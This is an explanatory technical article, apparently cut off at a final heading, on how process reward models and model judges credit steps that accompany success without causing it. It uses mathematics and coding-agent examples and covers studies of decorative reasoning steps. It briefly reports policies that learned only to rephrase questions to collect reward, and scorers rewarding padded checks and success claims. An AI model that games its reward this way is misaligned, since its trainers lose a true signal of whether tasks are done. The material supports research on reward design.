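# Process reward models and model judges that credit steps which accompany success without causing it

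## What does it mean to credit a step that did not cause success?

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some scores cover the whole attempt, while others cover individual steps. Step scores come from either a process reward model (PRM), which is trained to score steps, or a model judge, which is a general language model prompted to give scores. Spurious credit is credit that such a scorer gives to a step for a feature that accompanies success but does not cause it. For example, a restated goal, a confident sentence or an extra routine check can appear in most successful attempts without affecting the result.

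The policy is the language model being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing the next piece of text or the next action. A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task, including any tool outputs, and is divided into steps. In a mathematics solution, a step is a passage of reasoning. When the policy works as an agent, meaning that it acts through tools, a step is a single action and the text around it. The prefix is everything in the trajectory up to a given point. An outcome reward is given once, at the end, and depends only on whether the attempt solved the task.

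Suppose a coding agent is asked to fix a bug in how a program reads dates. Hidden tests are run at the end to check the fix. The agent restates the goal, searches the repository for the function that parses dates, and edits the right file. The editing tool automatically runs the project's own date test, which passes. The agent then runs the same test again, without having changed anything since, and announces that the bug is fixed. The hidden tests pass, and the outcome reward is 1.

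### One reward for the whole attempt

That 1 applies to the whole trajectory and doesn't show how much the edit and the restatement each contributed. This is the credit assignment problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on it from January 2024 to July 2026. The problem grows with the length of the trajectory. By the survey's figures, a solution to a grade-school problem from GSM8K has 3 to 10 steps, while a software repair task from SWE-bench takes 20 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

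Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, makes no attempt to divide the reward. The policy tries the same task several times, and each attempt receives an advantage, a number for how much better it did than the group. In the form that *VeriGate* (2026) gives, attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma(r)}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma(r)$ its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then pushes the probability of every token in an attempt up or down according to that one number. In the coding example the edit gets +1.73, and so do the restatement, the second test run and the announcement. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing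 from the task.

This is crude, but it has no built-in preference for inert steps, which have little or no effect on the outcome. From the same prefix, a step that changes nothing leads to failure as often as skipping it would, so over enough attempts the upward and downward updates roughly cancel. But the credit for any single attempt is noisy. In Zhang's example, an agent gets the same credit for choosing the right programming interface as for formatting its output. With a hundred turns in a trajectory, averaging out the noise takes a very large number of attempts. Step scores are meant to reduce this noise, but they bring a risk that outcome rewards mostly lack. A scorer's bias toward a certain kind of step pushes in the same direction every time, so it does not average out.

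### What the scorers compute

A PRM gives each step a score. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) follows a design in which a special marker comes after every step and a small network turns the model's internal state at that marker into a probability. Because the model processes text from left to right, the score depends only on the problem and the steps so far.

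Papers differ on what the probability refers to. Gadetsky and colleagues mean the probability that the step is correct, and they note that other researchers use the name PRM for a model that estimates whether the attempt will end in a correct answer. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses the second meaning and writes the score as $q_t = \Pr(\text{final answer is correct} \mid x, s_{\leq t})$, where $x$ is the problem and $s_{\leq t}$ the steps up to $t$. This score is a property of the whole prefix. The two meanings are easy to confuse because both come from work on mathematics and both produce a number between 0 and 1.

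In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N complete attempts and the scores determine which one is used. In beam search, the policy proposes several next steps for unfinished attempts, and the search keeps only the highest-scoring prefixes. In reinforcement learning, the scores serve as rewards, alone or added to the outcome reward, and so affect what the policy writes in future.

A model judge needs only a prompt. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes one for mathematics. The prompt presents the problem and a solution in numbered paragraphs, instructs the judge to work out where the reasoning first becomes invalid, and then requires a 1 or a 0 for each paragraph and for the final answer. A 1 means the paragraph is correct and remains valid given what precedes it. The scale cannot mark a paragraph as correct but useless, so a faithful restatement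 of the problem gets the same 1 as the decisive step. Unlike a PRM of the kind described above, the judge has the entire solution in its input when it scores the first paragraph.

*PRISM* (2026) scores each attempt by combining step labels of +1, 0 or −1 with the verifier's own verdict on the final answer. If the verifier judges the answer wrong, the attempt scores below 0.3, however clean its steps look. If it judges the answer right, the attempt scores at least 0.5, and more if the steps are clean. The neutral label, 0, helps only if the verifier uses it for steps that do nothing.

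### The causal effect of a step

To ask whether a step changed the outcome is to ask about an attempt that never took place, one with the same prefix and a different step. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, define the effect of replacing action $a$ with $a'$ at step $t$ as

$$\theta_t(a,a') = \mathbb{E}\left[Y_{A_t=a'} - Y_{A_t=a} \mid \tau_{1:t-1}\right]$$

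where $Y$ is the final outcome, $A_t$ the action at step $t$ and $\tau_{1:t-1}$ the prefix before it. One goes back to the moment before the step, puts the alternative in its place, lets the policy carry on many times, and compares the average outcome with the average after the original step. If $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the result is a change in the probability of success. Zhang writes the same kind of contrast the other way round, original minus alternative. His sign is the handier one, since a helpful step then comes out positive.

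A step's effect on success depends on the alternative it is compared with. Editing the right file has a large effect compared with editing the wrong file, but none compared with a different edit that works equally well. Zhang argues more generally that changing the reference action, or the policy that continues after it, changes the quantity being measured, and that researchers should state both before they speak of "credit".

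There is a related quantity that needs no named alternative. He and colleagues define the value of a prefix as the outcome one should expect given everything so far, and the increment as the amount by which a step moves it:

$$v_t = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \tau_{1:t}, q, G], \qquad \Delta_t = v_t - v_{t-1}$$

Here $q$ is the task description and $G$ the repository, so $v_0$ is the chance of success before the agent has done anything. The increments add up to $Y - v_0$ because the intermediate values cancel. If the agent had a 0.40 chance at the start and succeeded, the increments for its steps add up to 0.60.

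For an agent, the increment has two parts. One is the effect of the action, measured against what the policy would do on average at that point. The other comes from what the tool returned. A web search can time out or come back with exactly the right page, and the chance of success moves either way although the agent made the same choice. (A tool's output may also merely reveal a success that earlier steps had already caused.)

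In *Rewarding Progress*, a study of mathematical reasoning, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that a step's reward should be the change it makes to the chance of success, not the chance of success after it (its value). Suppose a beam search holds two unfinished solutions. The policy proposes a step that lowers the more promising solution's chance of success by 0.05, and a step that raises the weaker solution's chance by 0.20. Ranking by value keeps the harmful step, because it starts from a better position, and discards the helpful one. In reinforcement learning, measuring the change with the policy's own success rate would add nothing, because it yields the same update as the outcome reward alone. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress by the success rate of a different model, which they call the prover.

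They also consider a step that just restates the question. A strong prover can solve the problem equally well before and after the restatement, so the increment is zero while the value stays high. When they used the values of strong provers as rewards in reinforcement learning, the resulting policies only rephrased the question and did not solve it.

Here is the coding example with invented numbers. The value before the first step is 0.40, and a positive effect means the step helped.

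| Step | Judge's score | Value after the step | Increment | Alternative step | Causal effect against the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the goal | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.00 | Go straight to the search | 0.00 |
| Searches for the date function | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.20 | Open the file with the likeliest name | +0.15 |
| Edits the right file; the test passes | 0.90 | 1.00 | +0.40 | Edit a similar file | +0.70 |
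| Reruns the same test | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Go straight to the closing message | 0.00 |
| Announces success | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Stop with a neutral message | 0.00 |

The restatement, the rerun and the announcement have no effect, but they receive 2.55 of the 4.15 points the judge gives, about 61%.

A step that did not cause success can get a high score even when the scorer makes no mistake. A PRM that estimated the chance of success perfectly would score the rerun 1.00, because success is certain by then. A judge that detected errors perfectly would give the rerun full marks, because it contains no error. The mistake occurs when a training run treats either score as the rerun's share of the success.

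### Four properties behind one number

A high score can mean that the step is correct, that it is relevant to the task, that it resembles steps in successful trajectories, or that it changed the chance of success. The edit in the example has all four properties, so nobody needs to tell them apart in that case.

The rerun is correct because the command is right and the agent reports the result truthfully. It is also relevant because it tests the function with the bug. Competent agents test their work, so the successful trajectories used to train a scorer will contain many steps like it. But the code hasn't changed since the test last passed, so unless the test is erratic, it can only pass again. If the scorer gave the rerun 0.90 because it resembles what successful agents do, the credit is spurious.

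A check such as a first test run improves the chance of success if the test might fail and the agent would then fix the fault. The same command can be worth a lot at one point in a trajectory and nothing two steps later, so routine checks are hard to credit correctly for any scorer that judges a step by its wording.

Work on mathematical reasoning partly distinguishes steps that contribute to success from steps that only accompany it. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) sorts steps into positive, neutral and negative, where neutral means correct but without progress, and scores redundancy separately from validity. *ATTNPO* (2026) gives an annotating model a longer list of redundant behaviours in solutions that reach the right result, including further checks of reasoning that is already correct and trying a second method after finding the answer.

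These labels are still judgments from the text, which can also make a useful step look useless. Setlur and colleagues point out that a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach the right answer. A weak coding agent might lose track of the task if it did not restate the goal, and for that agent the 0.00 in the top row would be wrong. Finding out requires comparing the agent's continuations with and without the restatement, because reading it can't show whether it helped.

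In agent tasks, a useful step can look like a detour. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent that must leave the page to log in before it can post a comment. The login page takes the agent further from its target, but it can't post the comment without logging in. Agreement among human annotators doesn't show that a step affected the outcome either. He and colleagues observe that annotators may consistently mark a step as defective even though it has no identifiable effect on the outcome.

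### From step scores to a score for the attempt

How far inert steps distort the result depends on how the step scores combine. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines the minimum, the last score and the average. Others multiply the scores, and reinforcement learning usually adds them. With the invented scores from above, the rules treat the full trajectory and a bare one, with only the search and the edit, like this:

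| Rule | All five steps | Search and edit only |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Last score | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Sum | 4.15 | 1.60 |

Padding doesn't change the minimum as long as it scores above the weakest step. The product falls with every extra step that scores below 1, including useful ones. Under the sum, a third run of the same test would add another 0.90. If only the last score counts, the result depends entirely on the announcement, the only step that consists entirely of a claim of success.

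No single rule for combining step scores suits every scorer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) bases the choice on what the scores mean. A product or minimum makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct. If each score is instead the chance of eventual success, the last one already reflects the whole solution, and multiplying would combine estimates that depend on each other. In the paper's best-of-N tests, using the last score worked much better than a product or minimum for PRMs that estimate eventual success, but worse for PRMs trained on labels from humans or model judges. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) also reports that the last score worked poorly for PRMs trained on human step labels. For agent tasks, Xi and colleagues rank whole trajectories by the score of the final step.

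GRPO can also use step scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method then normalizes the step rewards and computes the advantage as a sum over the reasoning steps that follow. An inert step adds to that sum whenever its score is above the average used for normalization. This raises the advantage of earlier parts of the trajectory, so a well-scored rerun near the end also reinforces the search and the restatement before it.

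### Why tool use makes steps harder to check

In mathematics, a reader can check whether an equation follows from the one before it without knowing how the attempt ends. Zhang lists agent actions that can't be checked this way. The value of a search for "Python web scraping" depends on what it returns, the value of opening a link depends on where it leads, and whether it helped to ask the user for clarification is partly a matter of taste. Xi and colleagues add that a bad click on a web page may do no harm, since the agent can press the back button and return to where it was. Of the 42 papers that Zhang examined in full text, 32 propose methods that respond to this lack of local checks.

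The other approach is to measure the step's effect by trying again from the same prefix. This is easy for a mathematics solution, because the prefix is text and the policy can continue it any number of times. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out that some of an agent's actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are irreversible, so the experimenter cannot return to the earlier state and try again. Zhang also mentions less drastic obstacles, such as interfaces that time out, web pages that have changed since the last visit, and database contents that the agent sees only through its queries.

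A log of what an agent saw and did cannot, in general, show whether a step raised or lowered the chance of success. Zhang proves this with a small construction, illustrated here by an agent that chooses between two tools on a server with a hidden setting. The setting is A half the time and B half the time, the agent's choice always happens to match it, and every attempt succeeds. In one possible world, tool B works under both settings and tool A works only under setting A, so using B instead of A regardless of the setting raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points. In another, the roles are reversed, and using B lowers it by the same amount. Both worlds produce identical logs, so no scorer that works from the log alone, however capable, can determine whether tool B helps or hurts.

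He et al. had close to ideal conditions. Their coding agents only had to locate the files relevant to an issue, and the environment gave the same output every time they repeated an action. They ran 1,901 continuations and estimated 190 step effects. About 5% of these passed the usual significance threshold, which is what chance alone would produce, and none remained significant after correction for multiple testing. This does not show that the steps had no effect, because eight replays per prefix can reliably detect only large effects. For a yes-or-no outcome, the difference between two branches of eight replays has a standard error of about 0.25. The hypothetical +0.15 effect of the search in the table would need nearly ninety replays of each branch to be two standard errors from zero.

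## How often do steps that look useful change nothing?

Researchers can test whether a step in a mathematical solution matters by altering it and seeing whether the model's answer changes. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this for eleven language models in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* and found that a large share of steps made almost no difference. An "aha moment" is the point where a model pauses to check its own work.

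### The True-Thinking Score

The model first writes a full solution, and $y^*$ is the answer it gives with that whole solution in its input. To test a step $s$, the experimenters cut the solution off right after $s$, append the words "The final result is" and record the probability that the model assigns to $y^*$. They do this for all four combinations of keeping or altering $s$ and keeping or altering the steps before it. To alter a step, they add a small random offset between −3 and 3 to its numbers, or delete the step if it has none.

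Let $S_x(c)$ be the recorded probability, where $x$ is 1 for the original step and 0 for the altered one, and $c$ is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and 0 if they are altered. The True-Thinking Score is

$$\mathrm{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\,|S_1(1) - S_0(1)| + |S_1(0) - S_0(0)|\,\Big)$$

When the earlier steps are intact, the difference measures necessity, or how much the model's answer depends on this step. When the earlier steps are altered, it measures sufficiency, or how far this step alone can bring the model to the answer.

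Consider an example with invented numbers, in which a step checks an earlier result. Altering the check lowers the probability of $y^*$ from 0.97 to 0.96 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are altered. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.30)/2 = 0.155. A test of necessity alone would use only the first drop and suggest that the check has almost no effect, although the model relies on it when the earlier steps are altered.

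Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative when its score is 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it changes the probability by at most half a percentage point, averaged over the two conditions. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote were decorative. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has roughly a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for the much smaller Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally wrote fewer decorative steps, but not in strict order of size.

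The scores are very uneven. For a 7-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a harder contest, the mean was about 0.03. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. High and low scores alternated within the same solution, so the low-scoring steps were not all grouped at the end.

Most of the low-scoring steps are calculations, though some are restatements and checks. This may only reflect how much of a mathematics solution is calculation, so it doesn't show that a calculation is more likely than a check to change nothing. In one case, Nemotron3-Nano simplified a trigonometric expression to $\cot x$ and then checked the result by working through the expression again. Corrupting the numbers in that check changed the model's confidence in $\cot x$ by less than one part in a hundred billion.

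A check can also have no effect when the model needs it to correct an error. Zhao and colleagues collected cases in which the earlier steps contained errors, the check was correct, and the model still gave the wrong answer. During the check, they shifted the model's internal state in the direction that distinguishes high-scoring from low-scoring steps. At best, this corrected about 51% of the answers. The text of the check was the same with and without this shift, so a reader could not have told from the text whether the model was using the check.

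### Removing the low-scoring steps

Testing steps one at a time doesn't show whether many low-scoring steps matter together. To test this, Zhao and colleagues ranked the steps in Nemotron3-Super-120B's solutions to MATH problems by score, removed a share from the bottom or top of the ranking, and had the model answer from the remaining steps. Removing the lowest-scoring half mostly preserved accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

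This is good evidence that the score measures something real, but the test is easy to pass. Later steps tend to score higher, so the remaining half contains many steps from near the end, and some of these may already state the answer or be one line away from it. The model can then give the answer without the steps that originally led to it.

A training experiment avoids this problem, because the model has to write the solution itself. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 solutions from which they had removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps. According to their results table, the average length of its reasoning on MATH then fell from 732 tokens to 488, a cut of 33%, while accuracy stayed at 88%. They claim a cut of 66%, but that is close to the share that was left. On the easier GSM8K problems, the average length fell by a fifth, from 349 tokens to 279, and accuracy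 rose from 76% to 87%. A 33% cut on MATH still supports the main point, that the model could do without much of what it used to write.

### What the score can miss

The score measures a step's effect on the model's own answer, which may be wrong. A step that leads the model to a mistake scores high, because the mistake would have been less likely without it. The absolute values in the formula also discard the direction of the effect. A low score is therefore better evidence about credit than a high one, because a step that doesn't affect the answer can't have made it correct, whereas a high score may reflect either help or harm.

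A low score doesn't prove that a step is useless, though. The experimenters ask for the answer immediately after the step, before the model has built on it. An early step that sets up the right equation may be essential ten lines later, yet leave the immediate probability of $y^*$ near zero whether or not it is altered. This could partly explain why later steps score higher.

Small changes to numbers may also leave a step's main contribution intact. If a step introduces the idea of splitting a quadrilateral into two triangles, changing a coordinate from 2 to 4 does not remove the idea, and the model can take the correct coordinate from the problem statement. The experimenters delete steps that contain no numbers, which is a harsher test, but they use the same threshold for both tests. Zhao and colleagues describe the score as an approximate probe, suited mainly to mathematics.

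### Steps written after the answer has settled

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for inert steps by examining models' internal states. They studied nine open models on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, planning and science. After each step, they used the logit lens, which converts a network's intermediate state into probabilities for the next token, to measure the probability of the correct answer. They compared this probability with the text to see whether the solution had stated the answer yet.

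In one mathematics problem, the model had to find which of five runners had the highest average speed. The probability of the right name was 0.97 after the first step. The model then spent ten more steps on the runners' speeds, all arithmetically correct, and the probability never moved by more than 0.03. Li and colleagues call such steps confabulated, and these steps accounted for 58.0% of the 168,302 mismatches between reading and text.

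A closer analysis covered 314 solutions with 1,704 confabulated steps. The model's leading answer did not change during any of these steps. Li and colleagues treat this as their key finding, arguing that genuine checking would sometimes lead to a revision.

But most of that result comes from how the steps were selected. A step counted as confabulated only if it changed the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.02. A check that uncovered an error and overturned the answer would normally have moved the probability much further and been excluded from the sample. In 66.3% of the steps, the probability was above 0.8, so a change that small could not have put another answer in the lead. The frequency of confabulated steps is more informative. In solutions that contained any, they made up 30.9% of all steps on average.

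Li and colleagues also ran two tests that, unlike the True-Thinking Score, measure whether the final answer is correct. In 1,733 solutions, they replaced a confabulated step with text of the same length from another solution. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, indistinguishable from no change. Replacing a nearby or random step lowered it by about 2 points. The difference is statistically significant, but even randomly chosen steps were rarely indispensable, presumably because the rest of the solution was still there. But replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles with invented words.

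In the other test, Li and colleagues cut solutions off at a confabulated step and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher than when they cut one or two steps away, and 7.8 points higher than when they cut at a random place. The comparison somewhat favors confabulated steps, because they always picked the one with the highest probability of the correct answer. On the mathematics benchmark, cutting at a confabulated step had no advantage over a nearby cut (−0.3 points). They suggest that on computation-heavy tasks the cut removes real computation. This exception matters more here than the average because most research on PRMs concerns mathematics.

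Another of their examples shows how the readings can mislead. A model had to find the minimum of an expression. It derived the bound of 16 from a standard inequality, but the probability of the answer stayed at 0.00. The probability jumped to 1.00 in the next step, when the model wrote that the minimum was therefore 16. This measure would wrongly give all the credit to the step that stated the answer and none to the step that derived the bound. Li and colleagues accept that the logit lens may capture the answer's wording and not the model's knowledge of the solution.

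Reasoning as a whole can improve accuracy even when many of its steps could be changed individually without lowering it. Across the five models that Li and colleagues tested both ways, average accuracy was 27.0% without written reasoning and 68.6% with it. Neither study measured how a PRM would score the inert steps, so Li and colleagues' warning that PRMs may reward fluent continuation after the answer has settled is a conjecture.

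### When a check matters

A check that passes usually leaves the answer unchanged, so either method is likely to count it as having no effect. That is unfair if the answer would have changed had the check failed.

Suppose a coding agent has written a patch that is right with probability 0.8. The agent can submit it immediately or first run a test that passes exactly when the patch is right. If the test fails, the agent repairs the patch successfully half the time. Running the test first raises the probability of success from 0.8 to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, a gain of 0.1.

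The test now passes, and the estimate rises again, from 0.9 to 1.0. The patch was already right before the test ran, so the test revealed its correctness without causing it. If the test had failed, the estimate would have dropped to 0.5. The test passes 80% of the time, so the average change is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.

He and colleagues give the general form of this split. Let $w_t$ be the expected outcome once the agent has chosen its action but before the tool has returned anything. The increment $\Delta_t$ from $v_{t-1}$ to $v_t$ then passes through $w_t$:

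$$\Delta_t = \underbrace{(w_t - v_{t-1})}_{\text{action effect}} + \underbrace{(v_t - w_t)}_{\text{observation effect}}$$

The starting value $v_{t-1}$ already averages over the actions the policy might take at that point, so the action effect is relative to the policy's usual behaviour.

The table applies the split to three versions of the test call. It compares each version with submitting without the call, which amounts to assuming that the policy hardly ever makes the call.

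| Test call | Estimate before the call | After the call, result unknown | After a pass | Action effect | Observation effect of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test; agent repairs half its failures | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| First test; agent never repairs | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Identical second test after a pass | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

If the agent never repairs anything, the test call doesn't affect the outcome, but a pass still raises the estimate from 0.8 to 1.0. The total increment after a pass is 0.2 in both of the first two rows. In general, if the patch is right with probability $q$ and the agent repairs a share $r$ of its failures, the action effect is $(1-q)r$ and the observation effect of a pass is $(1-q)(1-r)$, which add up to $1-q$ for any $r$. So even a scorer that predicted the increment perfectly would give a passing test the same score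 whether or not the agent ever acts on a failure.

The same arithmetic explains why a passed check seems, in hindsight, to have changed nothing. In four out of five attempts the test passes, and leaving it out would have made no difference. The whole gain comes from the fifth attempt, where the test fails. An analysis that covers only steps where nothing changed leaves out the attempts where checking helps.

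The action effect compares a step with the policy's average, so a useful check gets less credit the more routinely the agent performs it. If the policy runs the test half the time and otherwise submits, its average is 0.85 and the call's action effect is only +0.05. If it always runs the test, the average is 0.9 and the action effect is zero, although running the test is still worth 0.1 more than not checking at all.

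### Checks in practice

Real tests are less reliable than the one in the example. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark on which coding agents add features to a program in stages, compares the agents' own final tests with hidden tests of the requested feature. The hidden tests passed 52.9% of the time when the agent's last test had passed and 47.9% when it had failed, among groups of attempts at the same stage that included both results. A pass is still informative here, but the difference is only about 5 percentage points. The agents also often dismissed failures, which keeps $r$ low. Claude Opus 5.5 spent about 15% of its tool calls on testing, whether or not it had failed the previous stage.

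Checks help more when their result decides the next action. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) deals with tool calls that report an error although the action may have gone through. An agent that retries without checking can carry out the action twice. On a task that involved activating a customer's account, this led to duplicates in 72% of cases at the highest fault rate, compared with 20% when the agent first checked whether the action had already happened. Checking without retrying did about as well as checking and then retrying, so most of the benefit came from the check.

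The comparison is rougher in mathematics and logic. Li and colleagues appended a sentence to finished solutions in which the model says it will verify each step, then let the model continue. Accuracy rose from 27.5% to 77.5% for Qwen 3.5 9B on 40 logical deduction problems, but fell from 87.5% to 65.0% for Llama 3.1 8B on 40 PrOntoQA problems. A scorer that gives a fixed bonus for saying a check will follow would be wrong in the second case.

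A tool call's output is an equally poor guide to its effect. He et al. describe a text search that finds nothing. The search adds no content for later steps to use, but it may lead the agent to give up on a directory. If that was the right directory, the empty result decides the outcome. Conversely, a long file can add thousands of tokens to the agent's input without changing anything it does afterwards.

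### Counting repeated calls

In tool use, exact repeats are the clearest candidates for checks that change nothing, and there are several rules for counting them. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) studies coding agents that have already received decisive evidence about a fault and counts every request after the first that has the same tool name and parameters. *CARE-PO* (2026) has a model judge label a call as repeated if it closely matches an earlier one in tool, arguments and output. A trajectory that ends in three or more such calls in a row counts as a loop.

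*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) groups the test runs between two patches by the test they execute. It keeps the last run in each group as possibly relevant to the agent's decision and flags the earlier ones as redundant. If an agent runs a test three times and it passes each time, the rule correctly counts two redundant runs but flags the wrong two, because only the first pass gave the agent new information. This is harmless for estimating cost, but if the flags were used as step labels, they would penalize the useful first run and leave the redundant last run unpenalized.

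These rules don't give a figure for agents comparable to the 30 to 60% of steps that are decorative in mathematics, because they measure how similar calls are to each other, not whether success would have been less likely without them. The replay experiments by He and colleagues were meant to measure that effect, but eight replays per prefix were too few to determine it for any single step.

Similarity between steps can also be misleading. In one coding example, the agent failed eight times to run a test because it kept using a command that could not find the module, then succeeded with a different command. The rule treats all nine as runs of the same test and flags the first eight, although a failed command at least rules out one way of running it. An agent that checks five times whether a long job has finished, and gets the same reply each time, also makes near-identical calls with near-identical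 outputs, but it could not have known beforehand which checks would be redundant.

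## Why do learned scorers come to credit such steps?

A PRM learns from labelled steps, so what it rewards depends on what the labels measure. Measuring each step's causal effect would take too many replays for a training set with hundreds of thousands of labels. Developers instead take labels from human annotators, sampled continuations, a stronger model or the final outcome, and a step that changes nothing can receive a positive label from any of these sources.

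### Human labels

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems. They released them as PRM800K, which later work often uses to train process reward models.

Their instructions did separate useful steps from merely correct ones. A step was neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress, and negative otherwise. A faithful restatement of the problem should therefore be neutral. But the paper also describes the neutral label as covering ambiguous steps, including subtly misleading ones, so a harmless restatement and a poor suggestion can share a label.

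The distinction between neutral and positive steps disappears when the labels become scores. Lightman and colleagues tried counting neutral steps as positive and as negative, and best-of-N selection worked better when they counted as positive. That choice suits ranking solutions, because a restatement doesn't make a solution wrong, but it gives the restatement as much credit as a positive step.

An early phase of the data collection gave an early sign of the consequences. Annotators rated several candidates for the next step, and the solution continued from a random positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Solutions often got stuck in what Lightman and colleagues call "endless sequences" of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made very slow progress.

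### Monte Carlo labels

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the annotators with sampling, also in mathematics. A model known as the completer continues the solution several times from the end of a step, and the label depends on how many continuations reach the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the two usual versions. With $K$ continuations, where $a^{(k)}$ is the answer from continuation $k$ and $a^*$ the correct answer, they are

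$$\hat{y}^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\left[a^{(k)} = a^*\right], \qquad \hat{y}^{\text{hard}} = \max_{k}\, \mathbb{1}\left[a^{(k)} = a^*\right]$$

The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed. The hard label is 1 if any of them does.

Both labels measure the value of the whole prefix, so a step that contributes nothing gets the same value as the prefix before it. If a solution already has a 90% chance of success, restating the question gets a soft label of about 0.9.

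Hard labels give steps even more credit. If the chance of success after a step is $p$, the step gets a positive label with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, where $K$ is the number of continuations per step. The table uses $K=8$ and invented values of $p$.

| Step | Chance of success before | Chance after | Average soft label | Probability of a positive hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert, in a promising solution | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
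| Inert, on a hard problem | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Harmful, in a promising solution | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Helpful, on a hard problem | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.49 |

The harmful step gets a positive hard label twice as often as the helpful one. Setlur and colleagues found the same fault in ranking by value.

Stricter thresholds for accepting a step lowered performance in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, which tested values from 1/8 to 7/8 and recommends accepting a step if any continuation from it succeeds. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) follows the same rule and saves computation by using binary search to find the first error. If a continuation from the middle of the solution succeeds, the search moves to the later half, and the earlier steps count as correct without any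 continuations of their own. This procedure can locate an error efficiently, but it can't identify steps that contribute nothing to the solution.

The label also depends on the model that completes the solution, because it reflects that model's own chance of success (*SCAN*, 2025). A strong completer can recover from a bad step or succeed without a useful one, so its labels distinguish bad steps from useful ones less clearly.

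Labels can instead be based on how the success rate of continuations from each prefix compares with the rate from the prefix before. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) does this for models that write tests for code. The comparison removes much of the advantage a step gets from following a promising prefix, but a step that has no effect still gets a positive label unless the threshold requires an increase. For first steps, and after a prefix from which no continuation succeeded, the method uses an absolute threshold of 0.5. Human reviewers corrected 46 of 450 labels, about 10%, but they checked the reasoning in each step, not what would have happened without the step.

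### Labels from a stronger model

A stronger model can label each step, as a human annotator would. Gadetsky and colleagues insert a plus sign after each step before a supposed first error and a minus sign after the error itself, then measure the probability the model assigns to these signs instead of asking it for a verdict. A correct step that contributes nothing to the solution still gets a plus, just as it would get a 1 from a judge that can only answer 1 or 0.

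This method also produced its own spurious pattern. When the model scored several solutions together, the score could be very high simply because the supposed error was at the same position in each one, wherever the real errors were. Gadetsky and colleagues had to correct for this.

*PRO-Step* (2026) gives some evidence from tool use. It trains a PRM for a model that reasons, searches documents and answers questions, using labels from another model, QwQ-32B. Human reviewers agreed with 84% of the step labels in a sample of 50 trajectories. A separate audit compared the labels with a frontier model's using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps.

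For each reasoning step, the labeller had to decide whether it added new useful information, which is close to asking whether it was inert. *PRO-Step* attributes the low agreement (a kappa of 0.12) to the subjectivity of that question and notes that reasoning steps made up only 10% of the audit. Kappa can also be low when nearly all steps get the same label, so this value doesn't necessarily mean frequent disagreement. Even so, labels with such a low kappa are a weak basis for deciding which reasoning deserves credit.

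Combining label sources doesn't solve this. *The Lessons* keeps a mathematics solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and a model judge agree on where the first error is. This filter keeps about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on that data finds errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. But both sources mark a correct restatement as correct, so the filter doesn't remove solutions for containing one.

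### Labels from outcomes alone

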